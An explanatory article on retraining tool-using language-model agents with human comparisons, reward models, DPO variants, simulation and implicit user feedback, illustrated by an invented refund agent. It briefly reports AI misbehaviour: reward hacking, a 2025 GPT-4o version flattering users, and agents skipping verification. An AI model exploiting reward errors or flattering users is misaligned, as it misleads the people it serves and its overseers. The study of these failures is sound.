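# Retraining language-model agents with human feedback and simulated experience

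## What is retrained, and the cycle it goes through

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It reads an observation, takes an action such as calling a software tool, reads the result, and continues until it has finished. Companies use such agents to write code, query databases and deal with customers. The model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how probable each possible next piece of text is. Retraining means changing the weights of an agent that already works, so that it works better or differently. It draws on people's judgements of what the agent did and on practice in simulated environments, where no real customer can be harmed.

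### The loop, and a refund agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and each one lengthens the prompt, which can fill the context window, the limit on how much text the model can handle at once.

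In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and that she wants her $40 back. The agent looks up the order and finds that the parcel arrived twelve days ago. It fetches the shop's refund rules, which allow refunds on damaged goods for thirty days. It then issues the refund and tells her. If the parcel had arrived forty-five days ago, the agent should refuse and explain why.

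The retail part of *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that use tools, closely resembles this shop. It has an orders database, tools for reading and changing it, written rules, and a language model that plays the customer. The rules, which *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces, require the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else, to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes, and to hand over to a human only when a request falls outside what it can do.

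Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, has standard terms for these parts. The *state* is the whole situation at a given moment, including what the database holds, what the rules allow and whether the kettle is in fact cracked. The agent never sees all of it. It sees *observations*, such as the customer's message and the results of its tool calls, so its next action depends on the history so far, as *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. An *action* is a tool call or a message. The model produces both token by token, a token being a word or part of one, and the probability of a tool call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, with its observations, actions and outcome, and producing one is called a *rollout*. The *policy*, which here doesn't mean the shop's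 refund rules, is the agent seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation.

The *reward* is the number that training tries to increase. It can apply to a whole trajectory or to single steps, such as a small bonus for looking up an order before changing it. τ-bench scores the whole attempt. In one of its tasks, the agent succeeds only if its sole change to the database is to return a particular item and refund a particular card, and if its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. *Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026), which trains agents to call tools, likewise uses only the final reward of each trajectory.

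Retraining an agent differs from the older practice of tuning chatbots on people's preferences. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) treats the chatbot case as a one-step decision problem, with one prompt, one response and one score. An agent takes many steps in an environment that its actions change, and it may be scored only at the end. Much of the evidence on human feedback comes from chatbots, so it may not apply to agents.

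### Weights, prompts and memories

An agent's behaviour depends on both its weights and what Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, call the harness: the standing instructions in the prompt, the accumulated memory, the skill libraries and the code that runs the loop. If the refund agent keeps refunding parcels that arrived too long ago, the shop can add a sentence to the prompt, or store a note on the last mistake for the agent to retrieve next time. These changes don't count as retraining because they leave the weights the same.

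Methods that leave the weights frozen take much less compute, though, and they work. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) ran a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, through 109 tasks in four environments, and scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. Without adaptation, it succeeded in 28.8% of attempts. Replaying records of earlier attempts in the prompt, with the weights frozen, raised that to 49.4%, the largest gain from any single method. Adding reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%.

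Updating the weights raised the score by only two points, though each environment offered only 21 to 44 tasks to train on. The change in behaviour is more interesting. Agents that relied on replayed records saved effort by looking things up less, but they also often skipped inspecting and verifying the current task. Reinforcement learning helped restore these checks while still saving effort.

Prompts and memories take up room in the context window, and the model uses computation every time it reads them. An agent can also lose the improvements they bring. Chen and colleagues had one method rewrite part of an agent's prompt over fifty tasks in which the agent needed to ask the user for missing details, and accuracy on such tasks rose by 15.5 points. After fifty more tasks, in which the user had supplied everything and needless questions counted against the agent, only 2.5 points of that gain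 remained.

Changes to a model's weights persist without taking up space in the prompt. But Chen and colleagues point out that retraining after every session is prohibitively expensive, and that training on a few recent interactions weakens the model's general abilities. Developers therefore retrain in batches.

### Imitation and reward

Supervised fine-tuning is imitation. The shop gathers trajectories in which its best staff handled requests well, and training adjusts the weights so that, in each situation those people faced, the agent gives a higher probability to what they did. In symbols, training minimises

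L = − Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where aᵢ is the expert's action in situation sᵢ and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the policy gives it. No reward enters anywhere.

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of October 2025, most language agents learned by imitating expert records, and describes the drawbacks. During this training, the agent never sees the results of its own actions. Good staff seldom open the wrong order, so their records contain few examples of how to recover from doing so. The agent will sometimes open the wrong order, land in a situation its training never covered, and compound the error. Expert records are also expensive to collect. As a partial remedy, Zhang, Chen and colleagues let agents try their own actions at points along the expert trajectories and trained them on what happened next, still without rewards. Across eight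 environments, this raised success rates by an average of 9.6 points over plain imitation.

Reinforcement learning starts from the agent's own attempts. The agent might handle the same request sixteen times, giving the right refund in some attempts but not in others. Training raises the probability of the actions in attempts that scored above average and lowers it for the rest. This requires a person or system to score the attempts, but no one has to demonstrate the right answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PPO and GRPO as the dominant algorithms in current practice. They differ in how they estimate whether a result is better than expected. Developers typically run supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

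### The objective, and what β does

If training maximises reward and nothing else, it will also exploit whatever errors there are in the reward, a failure known as reward hacking. The usual objective therefore has a second term:

J(π) = E[R(τ)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here R(τ) is the reward of a trajectory τ, and E[R(τ)] is its average over the trajectories that the retrained policy π produces. The reference policy π₀ is an earlier version of the agent, and training should not move π too far from it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the model after supervised fine-tuning as the common choice for π₀.

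The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the reference policy. It is the log-probability that the retrained policy gives to the actions in a trajectory, minus the log-probability that the reference policy gives to the same actions, averaged over trajectories that the retrained agent produces. It is zero if the two policies agree everywhere, and it grows as the retrained agent does more things that the earlier version would hardly ever have done. The environment's probabilities cancel in the subtraction, because the database answers a given call in the same way whichever version made it.

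The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference policy. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the exact form of the best policy for a single choice between options: each option's probability under the reference policy is multiplied by exp(R/β), and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on the forty-five-day-old parcel, and the reference policy wrongly pays in 80% of attempts and refuses in 20%. Refusing earns a reward of 1 and paying earns 0. The best policy then refuses in about 22% of attempts when β is 10, 40% when β is 1, and more than 99.9% when β is 0.1.

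A large β therefore keeps the agent close to its original behaviour, including its faults. Lowering β gives the reward more influence, even when the reward is wrong. Rewards often come from a reward model, which is trained on past human judgements to predict which behaviour people prefer. If a faulty reward model gave paying the reward of 1, a small β would push the agent towards paying every time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) justifies the penalty on the grounds that it keeps the policy near the kind of behaviour the reward model learned to score.

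Some developers set β to zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the objective then makes no reference to the original model, which can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of skills the model had before. However, *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several works that report better performance without the penalty, and Mirtaheri and colleagues also left it out of their GRPO runs. A plausible reason is that a test suite or a database check leaves less error to exploit than a learned reward model does, though the risk of forgetting would remain.

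### Whose trajectories

Retraining data becomes outdated as the agent changes. Trajectories are on-policy if they come from the version of the agent now in training, and off-policy if they come from any other version. The records of the shop's human staff are also off-policy.

Off-policy data is a problem because it records the behaviour of a different policy from the one being trained. Suppose last spring's agent offered a replacement kettle in 2% of cases and the present one does so in 60%. The old logs hold few examples of what is now the agent's main behaviour. The standard correction, importance sampling, weights each old action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, so every replacement in the logs counts thirty times. This is correct on average, but a few records dominate the update and make it erratic.

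Yang and colleagues find that reinforcement learning on language models is overwhelmingly on-policy, meaning that developers sample fresh trajectories, use them for a few updates and then discard them. This is practical because generating a trajectory usually requires only computation. That is true in a simulated shop, but with real customers, developers have to wait for more people to ask for refunds before they have a fresh batch of data.

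### The cycle

Put together, retraining the refund agent goes round like this:

1. The current agent handles requests, from customers or in simulation, and the developers keep the trajectories along with any judgements that people passed on them.
2. They compute a reward for each trajectory, from those judgements, from a reward model or from a check on the database.
3. They update the weights to increase expected reward, usually with some penalty for moving away from the reference policy.
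4. They save the result as a checkpoint and test it against the version in service. They look for improvement and also for drift, meaning changes in skills or behaviour that retraining caused and nobody intended.
5. They release the checkpoint or reject it.
6. Whichever version is in service collects the next batch.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the whole cycle at Cursor, the company behind the coding agent Composer. It is a vendor's account of its own product. Each round begins with billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Cursor turns these into rewards, updates the weights, runs its test suites and deploys the new checkpoint if nothing important has got worse. A round takes about five hours, which is short enough to keep the data on-policy or nearly so. Even then, the signal is noisy enough to need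 large batches. Jackson and colleagues expect that off-policy data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

### Why two sources

Cursor has enough users to learn from them several times a day, but most companies do not. Human judgement is also slow and expensive to collect, and Yang and colleagues note that annotators disagree substantially on open-ended tasks such as creative work. When an agent learns in live service, its mistakes affect real people, and the live environment does not always reveal them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a web form that appears to go through, while the agent gets no feedback on whether it filled in each field correctly.

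Human judgement offers direct evidence of what people want. A database check can establish that a refusal complied with the thirty-day rule, but the customer, or someone who can read the refusal letter as a customer would, has to judge whether it was needlessly cold.

Simulation gives the agent experience in large quantities. A programmed environment runs the shop with ordinary code and a practice database, and the code computes the effects of each refund. A language-model simulator has no working shop behind it and instead predicts what the agent would observe after each action. *Democratizing Tool Learning* simulates its training environments entirely with a model of 8 billion weights. A simulated user is a language model that plays the customer. With these simulations, the refund agent can face the same attempted fraud a thousand times overnight without anyone losing money, even if it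 pays out every time.

The simulation may misrepresent the world, and it is probably least accurate about people. Jackson and colleagues find it much easier to simulate the computer that runs an agent's commands than the person instructing the agent. On customer-service tasks from τ-bench, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that simulated users behave differently from real ones, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that they are unreliable substitutes for people in evaluating agents. Neither result directly concerns training. But an agent that practises on simulated customers adapts to them, so a shop that can collect only a few human judgements would do well to use them on conversations with real customers and leave the order lookups to the practice database.

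## Turning human judgements into a training signal

The shop has to decide what to ask the people who read its agent's conversations. It could ask them to mark each attempt out of ten, but raters use scales differently. One person might give a seven where another gives a five, and the same person may mark more strictly by the end of an afternoon. Developers usually show a rater two attempts at the same request and ask which is better instead, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still choose the same attempt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that relative judgements are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

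Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train game-playing programs and simulated robots in 2017, and Ouyang and colleagues used them to train language models to follow instructions in 2022.

A comparison loses information. If both attempts wrongly pay for the forty-five-day-old parcel, the label marks the politer one as better but doesn't record that both broke the rules.

### Scores from comparisons

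To get from comparisons to numbers, developers use a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each attempt has a hidden score r, and that a rater prefers attempt A to attempt B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5. If A scores 1.2 higher than B, the probability is 0.77.

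A reward model is a language model that learns to supply these scores. Rafailov and colleagues describe the usual construction: developers take the model as it stands after supervised fine-tuning and add a layer that outputs a single number. They run both attempts of each pair through it and adjust the weights to minimise

L = − log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores A 1.2 above B. The loss is 0.26 if the rater also preferred A and 1.46 if the rater preferred B. The unexpected verdict also changes the scores more, because the correction is proportional to the probability the model gave to the verdict the rater didn't choose, which is 0.23 if the rater preferred A and 0.77 if the rater preferred B. Over many similar pairs, the corrections cancel out when the model's probability for A equals the share of raters' verdicts that favor A. The gap between the scores is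 then 1.2 if raters choose A 77% of the time and 2.9 if they choose it 95% of the time.

Only the differences between the scores of responses to the same request matter. Adding 100 to all of those scores doesn't change the predicted preferences, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the best policy under the KL penalty either. A reward of zero therefore has no meaning of its own, and the shop can't use it as a pass mark.

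The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that preferences fit on one scale. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Shani, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, drop this assumption. They train a model to predict directly which of two conversations is preferred, and then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

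### Direct preference optimisation

The classic procedure fits a reward model to human comparisons, then runs reinforcement learning against it with a KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues found that the same comparisons can train the policy directly, which they call direct preference optimisation (DPO). The RLHF Book's *Lecture 6*, a teaching text, derives DPO in four steps.

1. Solve the objective for the best policy. For a response y to a request x, it is π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.
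2. Turn the equation round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).
3. Put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But both responses answer the same request, so β log Z(x) appears in both scores and the subtraction removes it.
4. Replace π\* with the policy π that is in training, and take the negative logarithm:

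L = − log σ( β log [π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β log [π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)] )

where A is the preferred response. Nothing in this loss calls for a separate reward model. The policy supplies the score itself, as β times the logarithm of how much more probable a response has become since training began. At the start the policy equals the reference policy, both scores are zero, and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. Training then raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, and it gives most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without that weighting. As in reinforcement learning, a smaller β lets the same preferences move the agent further from the reference policy.

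In tests on models of up to 6 billion weights, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than reinforcement learning with PPO, and it matched or improved on PPO in summarising and single-turn dialogue. None of those tasks involves tools or more than one step. DPO can use only labelled pairs, whereas a reward model can score attempts that nobody has rated, including those the agent produces after training has changed it. In the standard recipe, the labelled pairs come from the reference policy, so they become off-policy as soon as training changes the agent.

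### Whole trajectories

To apply DPO to the refund agent, developers can treat an entire trajectory as the response. The observations in it serve only as context, as *PACT* (2026), a work on training agents to use tools, specifies. The environment's probabilities cancel, as they do in the KL divergence, which leaves

log [π(τ) / π₀(τ)] = Σₜ log [π(aₜ | hₜ) / π₀(aₜ | hₜ)]

where aₜ is the agent's action at step t and hₜ is everything that came before it. With τ⁺ for the preferred trajectory and τ⁻ for the rejected one, the loss is

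L = − log σ( β Σ over τ⁺ of log [π(aₜ | hₜ) / π₀(aₜ | hₜ)] − β Σ over τ⁻ of log [π(aₜ | hₜ) / π₀(aₜ | hₜ)] )

The software has to leave every token the environment produced out of the sums. A language model assigns probabilities to those tokens too, so including them would partly train the agent to predict what the database returns.

The formula for the best policy is only approximate here because it multiplies the probability of each whole trajectory by exp(R/β), as though the agent could choose all of it. The agent doesn't control how the environment responds, such as whether a customer is patient. The formula holds if the environment always responds to the same actions in the same way, but when chance plays a part, the agent gets credit for good luck.

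When the KL penalty applies at every step, each situation has its own Z, so trajectories that pass through different situations no longer share one. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with DMPO, a method that instead penalises changes in how often the agent visits each combination of situation and action. This yields a single constant for all steps. Longer trajectories still contain more copies of that constant, so DMPO also normalises by length. Shi, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that no loss can optimise the objective exactly in every changing environment.

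The result is the trajectory-level loss with a weight on each step. The weight falls as the attempt goes on, at a rate set by a discount factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, the first of ten actions has a weight of 1, the sixth has 0.37 and the tenth has 0.06. This seems poorly suited to a refund agent, which issues the payment near the end, though Shi and colleagues found that a factor closer to 1 works better when the rejected trajectories are of good quality.

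DMPO was tested on two models with 7 billion weights each, in simulated shopping, science and household tasks. The preferred trajectories were always an expert's and the rejected ones were the model's own attempts, so no rater compared anything. When the rejected set included garbled attempts, DMPO beat plain DPO in eight of ten comparisons, by at most 2.5 points out of 100. A further test on the science tasks gives stronger evidence for DMPO, because plain DPO got rapidly worse as the rejected trajectories grew longer and DMPO did not.

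### Which step made the difference

A preference between trajectories doesn't identify the step that decided it. Suppose that in one attempt at the forty-five-day-old parcel, the agent identifies the customer, looks up the order and refuses the refund. In another, it takes the same first two steps, then reads the refund rules, misunderstands them and pays. A rater prefers the first attempt. The shared steps cancel, but trajectory-level DPO lowers the probability of reading the rules with the same weight as the probability of paying, because both steps belong to the rejected attempt. Over thousands of pairs this should correct itself, since raters should prefer attempts that include reading the rules more often, but with only a few hundred pairs the agent may learn to skip the rules.

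Reinforcement learning from a single final reward has the same difficulty, called credit assignment. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, measured how much a finer signal helps. Their agent uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, and has search and programming tools. For each question, they sampled four attempts and scored them mainly on whether another model, GPT-4o, judged the answer correct, with small deductions for extra tool calls and steps. They paired the best attempt with the worst, then matched similar steps within each pair and also applied a DPO-style loss to each match. A final variant gave extra weight to matches that were still hard for the policy.

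| Training | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | GAIA | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% | 60.0% | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| Trajectory-level DPO | 61.6% | 61.5% | 21.3% | 30.0% |
| Matched steps added | 76.0% | 76.0% | 36.2% | 43.3% |
| Extra weight on hard matches | 81.6% | 81.5% | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| Reinforcement learning (Flow-GRPO) | 69.6% | 77.2% | 33.1% | 40.0% |

Bamboogle and 2Wiki contain questions that take several searches, GAIA has tasks for a general assistant, and AIME24 is a mathematics competition. On the two search benchmarks, trajectory-level DPO barely improved on the untrained agent, while the matched steps added more than 14 points. The AIME24 figures deserve less weight because the competition has only thirty problems, so the 13-point gain from matched steps amounts to four problems.

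The size of the gain is surprising, since matching the steps adds no new judgement. Each step in the better attempt counts as better than its counterpart only because the whole attempt won. The method would therefore still penalise reading the rules in a losing attempt if the software matched that step with a good one. Perhaps comparing similar steps is enough to remove much of the noise. A model did all the judging, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would cope with human raters' mistakes.

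### Judging single steps

The shop could instead collect judgements on individual steps. A convenient place is the point where two attempts diverge, with the same history h behind them and different actions after it. Because both actions follow the same history, Z cancels just as it does for two chatbot replies:

L = − log σ( β log [π(a⁺ | h) / π₀(a⁺ | h)] − β log [π(a⁻ | h) / π₀(a⁻ | h)] )

Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, built 161 pairs in roughly this way and filtered them using annotations of whether each action was correct. Tang tested the agent on 375 tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. ToolGraph, which guides the agent's choice of tools without changing its weights, raised the average reward from 0.304 to 0.338. DPO on the 161 pairs then raised it to 0.355.

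That last gain amounts to about six tasks, and Tang's method improves the agent within a single benchmark, so the result is weak evidence about performance elsewhere. Most of the gain came from the airline and retail tasks. In telecom, about half the attempts ran out of steps before the agent carried out any action, so training on preferences between actions may have had little to improve. Still, a small company could label 161 pairs.

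Individual steps are hard to judge because whether a step is good may depend on what follows. Shani and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that asks for more details when it could have answered at once. A rater can't know which was better without seeing how the user reacts and how the chatbot then responds. Similarly, the refund agent's request for a photograph of the cracked kettle may be a needless obstacle, or it may settle the claim.

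They tested this by training a small teacher model in conversations with a simulated student. One version learned from comparisons of whole conversations. Another learned from comparisons of single replies, where the judge was told to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation. The whole-conversation version won 54.8% of head-to-head comparisons when the models had 770 million weights, and 82% when they had 3 billion. Gemini Ultra supplied the training preferences and also judged the head-to-head comparisons, and no people took part.

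Shani and colleagues also tried playing both replies out to the end of the conversation before comparing them. This removes the need to guess what follows, but the whole-conversation version still won 59% of the time when a smaller model judged the results. They suggest that such labels become outdated because they reflect how well the policy at the time of labelling would continue from each reply, and training changes the policy. For example, if the agent gets better at reading photographs, asking for one becomes a better move than the old labels imply.

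Some methods use units longer than a single step but shorter than a whole trajectory. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists SDPO, which compares key segments of an interaction, and HPL, which divides trajectories into meaningful groups of actions. For the refund agent, a group might be the identity check, or everything that leads up to the refund decision. Such a group seems a sensible unit for a rater to judge, since it has a visible result but is short enough to show where the fault lies.

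### Reward models for whole conversations

Developers who train a separate reward model must also decide where the two halves of a pair should differ. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *MUSIC* that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs, or of longer conversations that differ only in the last turn. Such data give a reward model almost no training in telling apart two conversations that differ in the middle.

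MUSIC creates the missing pairs automatically. It takes the opening of an existing conversation and continues it twice, for up to five turns, with Gemini 1.5 Pro playing both user and assistant. The assistant answers properly in one continuation, but in the other it invents a slightly different question at each turn and answers that instead, fluently and without telling the user. Li and colleagues added about 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 from an existing dataset and used them to train a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with the same Bradley-Terry loss.

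On RewardBench, a test of mostly single-turn judgements, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. In the main test, the reward model chose the best of two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred conversations guided by the new reward model to those guided by the ordinary one, and the margin generally widened with more candidates. But Gemini 1.5 Pro also wrote the training pairs, so part of the gain may reflect its own preferences. The conversations were also short chats without tools, and the experiments did not test whether the method would teach a reward model to notice a wrong refund at step nine of thirty. The diagnosis of the data probably applies even more strongly to agents, though.

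### What raters miss

Everything so far assumes that the label is correct, but on a long trajectory it may be wrong. The agent's final message is short and in plain language, while its actions are spread across dozens of tool calls. Suppose the agent refunds $40 to a stranger's card by mistake, then refunds the right card and sends the customer a warm, accurate message. A rater who reads only the messages will see an excellent conversation and miss the mistaken refund. Raters may also lack the skills to spot some errors. Someone who can't read a database command, for example, won't notice that it altered every order in the shop.

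It is hard to say how often this happens, because the available figures mostly measure whether raters agree, and two raters who both skip the tool calls will agree with each other. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students judged whether phone agents had completed their tasks. They only had to answer yes or no, and they could replay a video, inspect every screenshot and read the agent's reasoning. Even so, any two of them gave the same verdict only 88.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

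Agreement falls when people are asked how the agent went wrong. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students with a background in agent safety classified 50 unsafe trajectories. They matched the benchmark's audited labels 82–86% of the time on where the risk came from and 80–88% on what harm resulted, but only 60–72% on the type of failure. Step-level feedback depends on judgements closer to identifying the type of failure. Replacing people with models would not solve this yet, since the best model that ATBench tested scored 16.5% on that task.

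*Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which audits the intermediate steps of agents in industrial work, found a similar divide when it compared human reviewers with a model acting as judge. Their agreement was moderate or better on fabricated facts and breaches of procedure, but only slight on faulty logic and mistaken references. The paper concludes that labelling these subtler errors reliably takes human expertise.

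Random slips do limited damage to training. If attentive raters would prefer A to B 95% of the time, but one verdict in ten is accidentally reversed, A still wins 86% of the comparisons. The gap between their learned scores shrinks from 2.9 to 1.8, but A still ranks higher. A blind spot that all the raters share is much worse, because collecting more labels only makes the reward model more confident in the error. If every rater overlooks the payment to the stranger, attempts that include such a payment will score well, and further training can teach the agent to make them.

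### Checklists, narrower questions and AI assistance

One approach is to tell raters exactly what to look for. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two specialists judged 216 trajectories of agents operating a computer, using safety criteria written for each case, and agreed on 210 of them (97.2%). An automated judge gave the same verdict as the specialists on 202 of those 210. The specialists' agreement rate is encouragingly higher than the 88.4% among graduate students, but the tasks and the raters' expertise also differed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the criteria.

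A checklist can also mislead if it only tests whether something happened at some point. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, warns that a check that accepts evidence from any single screenshot can count partial progress as success. A refund agent that opens the right order and then refunds a different one would pass that check. When *iOSWorld* used a model to judge whole trajectories, its verdicts agreed substantially with those of all four human annotators.

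Developers can also split the overall verdict into separate questions, including whether the agent identified the customer, whether it followed the thirty-day rule, and whether its message was kind. Narrow questions make a skipped tool call harder to overlook, and the shop can send technical questions to someone who reads code. Someone still has to decide how much a wrong payment should count relative to a cold message. The method is also slow. For *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three experts compared pairs on five dimensions after two hours of training, and each case took them 68 minutes on average. They were comparing plans and code for evaluating agents, which is probably harder than reading refund conversations.

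AI assistance reduces how much annotators have to search for errors. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators see the full trajectory beside a list of errors flagged by a judge model and decide whether each flag is right. This still took about 20 minutes per trajectory on τ-bench and 30 on data-analysis code. The dataset includes only trajectories in which at least one judge model flagged an error, so annotators never see errors in trajectories that every judge passed. Teams using this method should also give annotators a random sample of unflagged trajectories to find out what the judge model misses.

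At 20 minutes per trajectory, labelling a pair takes 40 minutes. One person working full time would need about 24 years to label the 73,000 pairs that Li and colleagues started from, but less than three weeks to label Tang's 161. For a shop with a few raters, this favours using them for careful comparisons at the points where attempts diverge, and getting most of the data from customers' ordinary use of the agent, which takes less effort to collect.

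## Learning from the people who use a deployed agent

Users keep or undo an agent's edits, buy what it recommends, correct it, complain, or leave, whether or not anyone asks them for feedback. Developers call these reactions implicit feedback. None of them measures exactly whether the agent did its job.

### What each reaction measures

GitHub first optimised its Copilot code completions to maximise the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that programmers accept. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so the company also began to measure how many accepted characters stay in the code. A completion that stays is better evidence of a useful suggestion than one that the programmer accepts and then deletes, though it may stay only because nobody read it.

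Thumbs up and thumbs down measure approval only among the people who click. Suppose 900 of the refund agent's customers are satisfied and 100 are not, and that 2% of the satisfied customers click thumbs up while 20% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs down. The shop gets 18 good ratings and 20 bad ones, although nine in ten customers were satisfied. This bias matters little for comparing two versions of the agent if the same kinds of people respond to both, but it matters a lot if the agent's behaviour changes who responds, for instance if a cold refusal makes people leave without clicking.

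User approval is also a poor guide to whether the agent followed the rules. The customer with the forty-five-day-old parcel may well give a thumbs down to a correct refusal and a thumbs up to a refund the rules don't allow. OpenAI has said that a reward based on such ratings may have helped make a 2025 version of GPT-4o flatter its users.

A purchase costs money, so few people make one out of politeness. But purchases also depend on price and stock, and customers can usually buy only what the agent showed them. Complaints come from people who noticed a fault and thought it worth reporting. Silence might mean that a customer was satisfied, got distracted or went to another shop.

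Corrections that users make during a conversation are more informative but harder to detect. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the user messages in about a hundred real conversations with chatbots. Feedback was common in later messages, and most of it was negative. Users rephrased their request, pointed out a mistake, with or without saying how to fix it, or asked for something the reply had left out. Any of these can mean that the reply was bad or that the first request was vague. When GPT-4o-mini searched the same conversations for feedback, it found only 36% of the messages that contained any. Some of the rare praise was for complying with requests that the chatbot should have refused.

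Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on improved answers to the requests that had drawn complaints. GPT-4o-mini wrote these answers, sometimes given the complaint and sometimes not. Including the complaint raised scores in three of four comparisons on a set of short questions, but lowered scores in all four comparisons on longer, more detailed requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to infer unstated wishes may make it follow explicit instructions less closely.

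A user's thanks can be a misleading training signal. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small agents every night on the attempts that a separate model judged users approved of, based on their reactions. On the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, Gemini 3 Flash played the customers, who could not see the database. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights and thanked it warmly, although it had not completed the task. The separate model mostly read the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures, because the customers were wrong about whether the agent had succeeded.

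After thirty days, training on attempts that customers had thanked it for had cut the larger agent's score on all test tasks from 23% to 4%. Training this agent, which has 1.7 billion weights, on attempts that had truly succeeded also lowered the score, to 13%, so mistaking thanks for success explains only part of the drop. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where training on true successes raised the score from 28% to 35% and training on thanked attempts cut it from 25% to 2%. Each result is an average of three runs, with simulated customers and models far smaller than most deployed agents.

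Interpreting users' reactions more accurately helps when the users know the outcome. In a simulated shop, Kongsilp had the separate model first judge whether a reaction was a clear verdict. The share of polite complaints and give-ups that it misread as success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. But clear approval was rare, so the agent had about two attempts a day to learn from. Four of five agents did well for two weeks and then declined, and the experiment did not establish why. Kongsilp recommends trusting a verdict only where the user can check the result. The refund customer can check whether $40 reached her account, but she can't tell whether the agent also changed somebody else's order.

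### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor first trained on live reactions with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

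so Tab gains by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. By Cursor's figures, the retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher.

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer. The company collects billions of tokens of use, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new checkpoint and releases it. The tests include its own CursorBench. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor serves each checkpoint to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model, and that software in the editor records how they respond.

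Each round takes about five hours. The reason for the hurry lies in the update rule, which Jain gives as

∇J = E[ ∇ log π(a | s) · R(s, a) ]

The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make action a more probable in situation s. Training multiplies this gradient by the reward R and averages the result over actions, which must come from the current policy. After one update, the stored actions belong to the previous policy, and Cursor can collect new actions only by releasing the new checkpoint and observing what it does. If that took a month, Cursor would have to choose between updating once a month and training on stale data.

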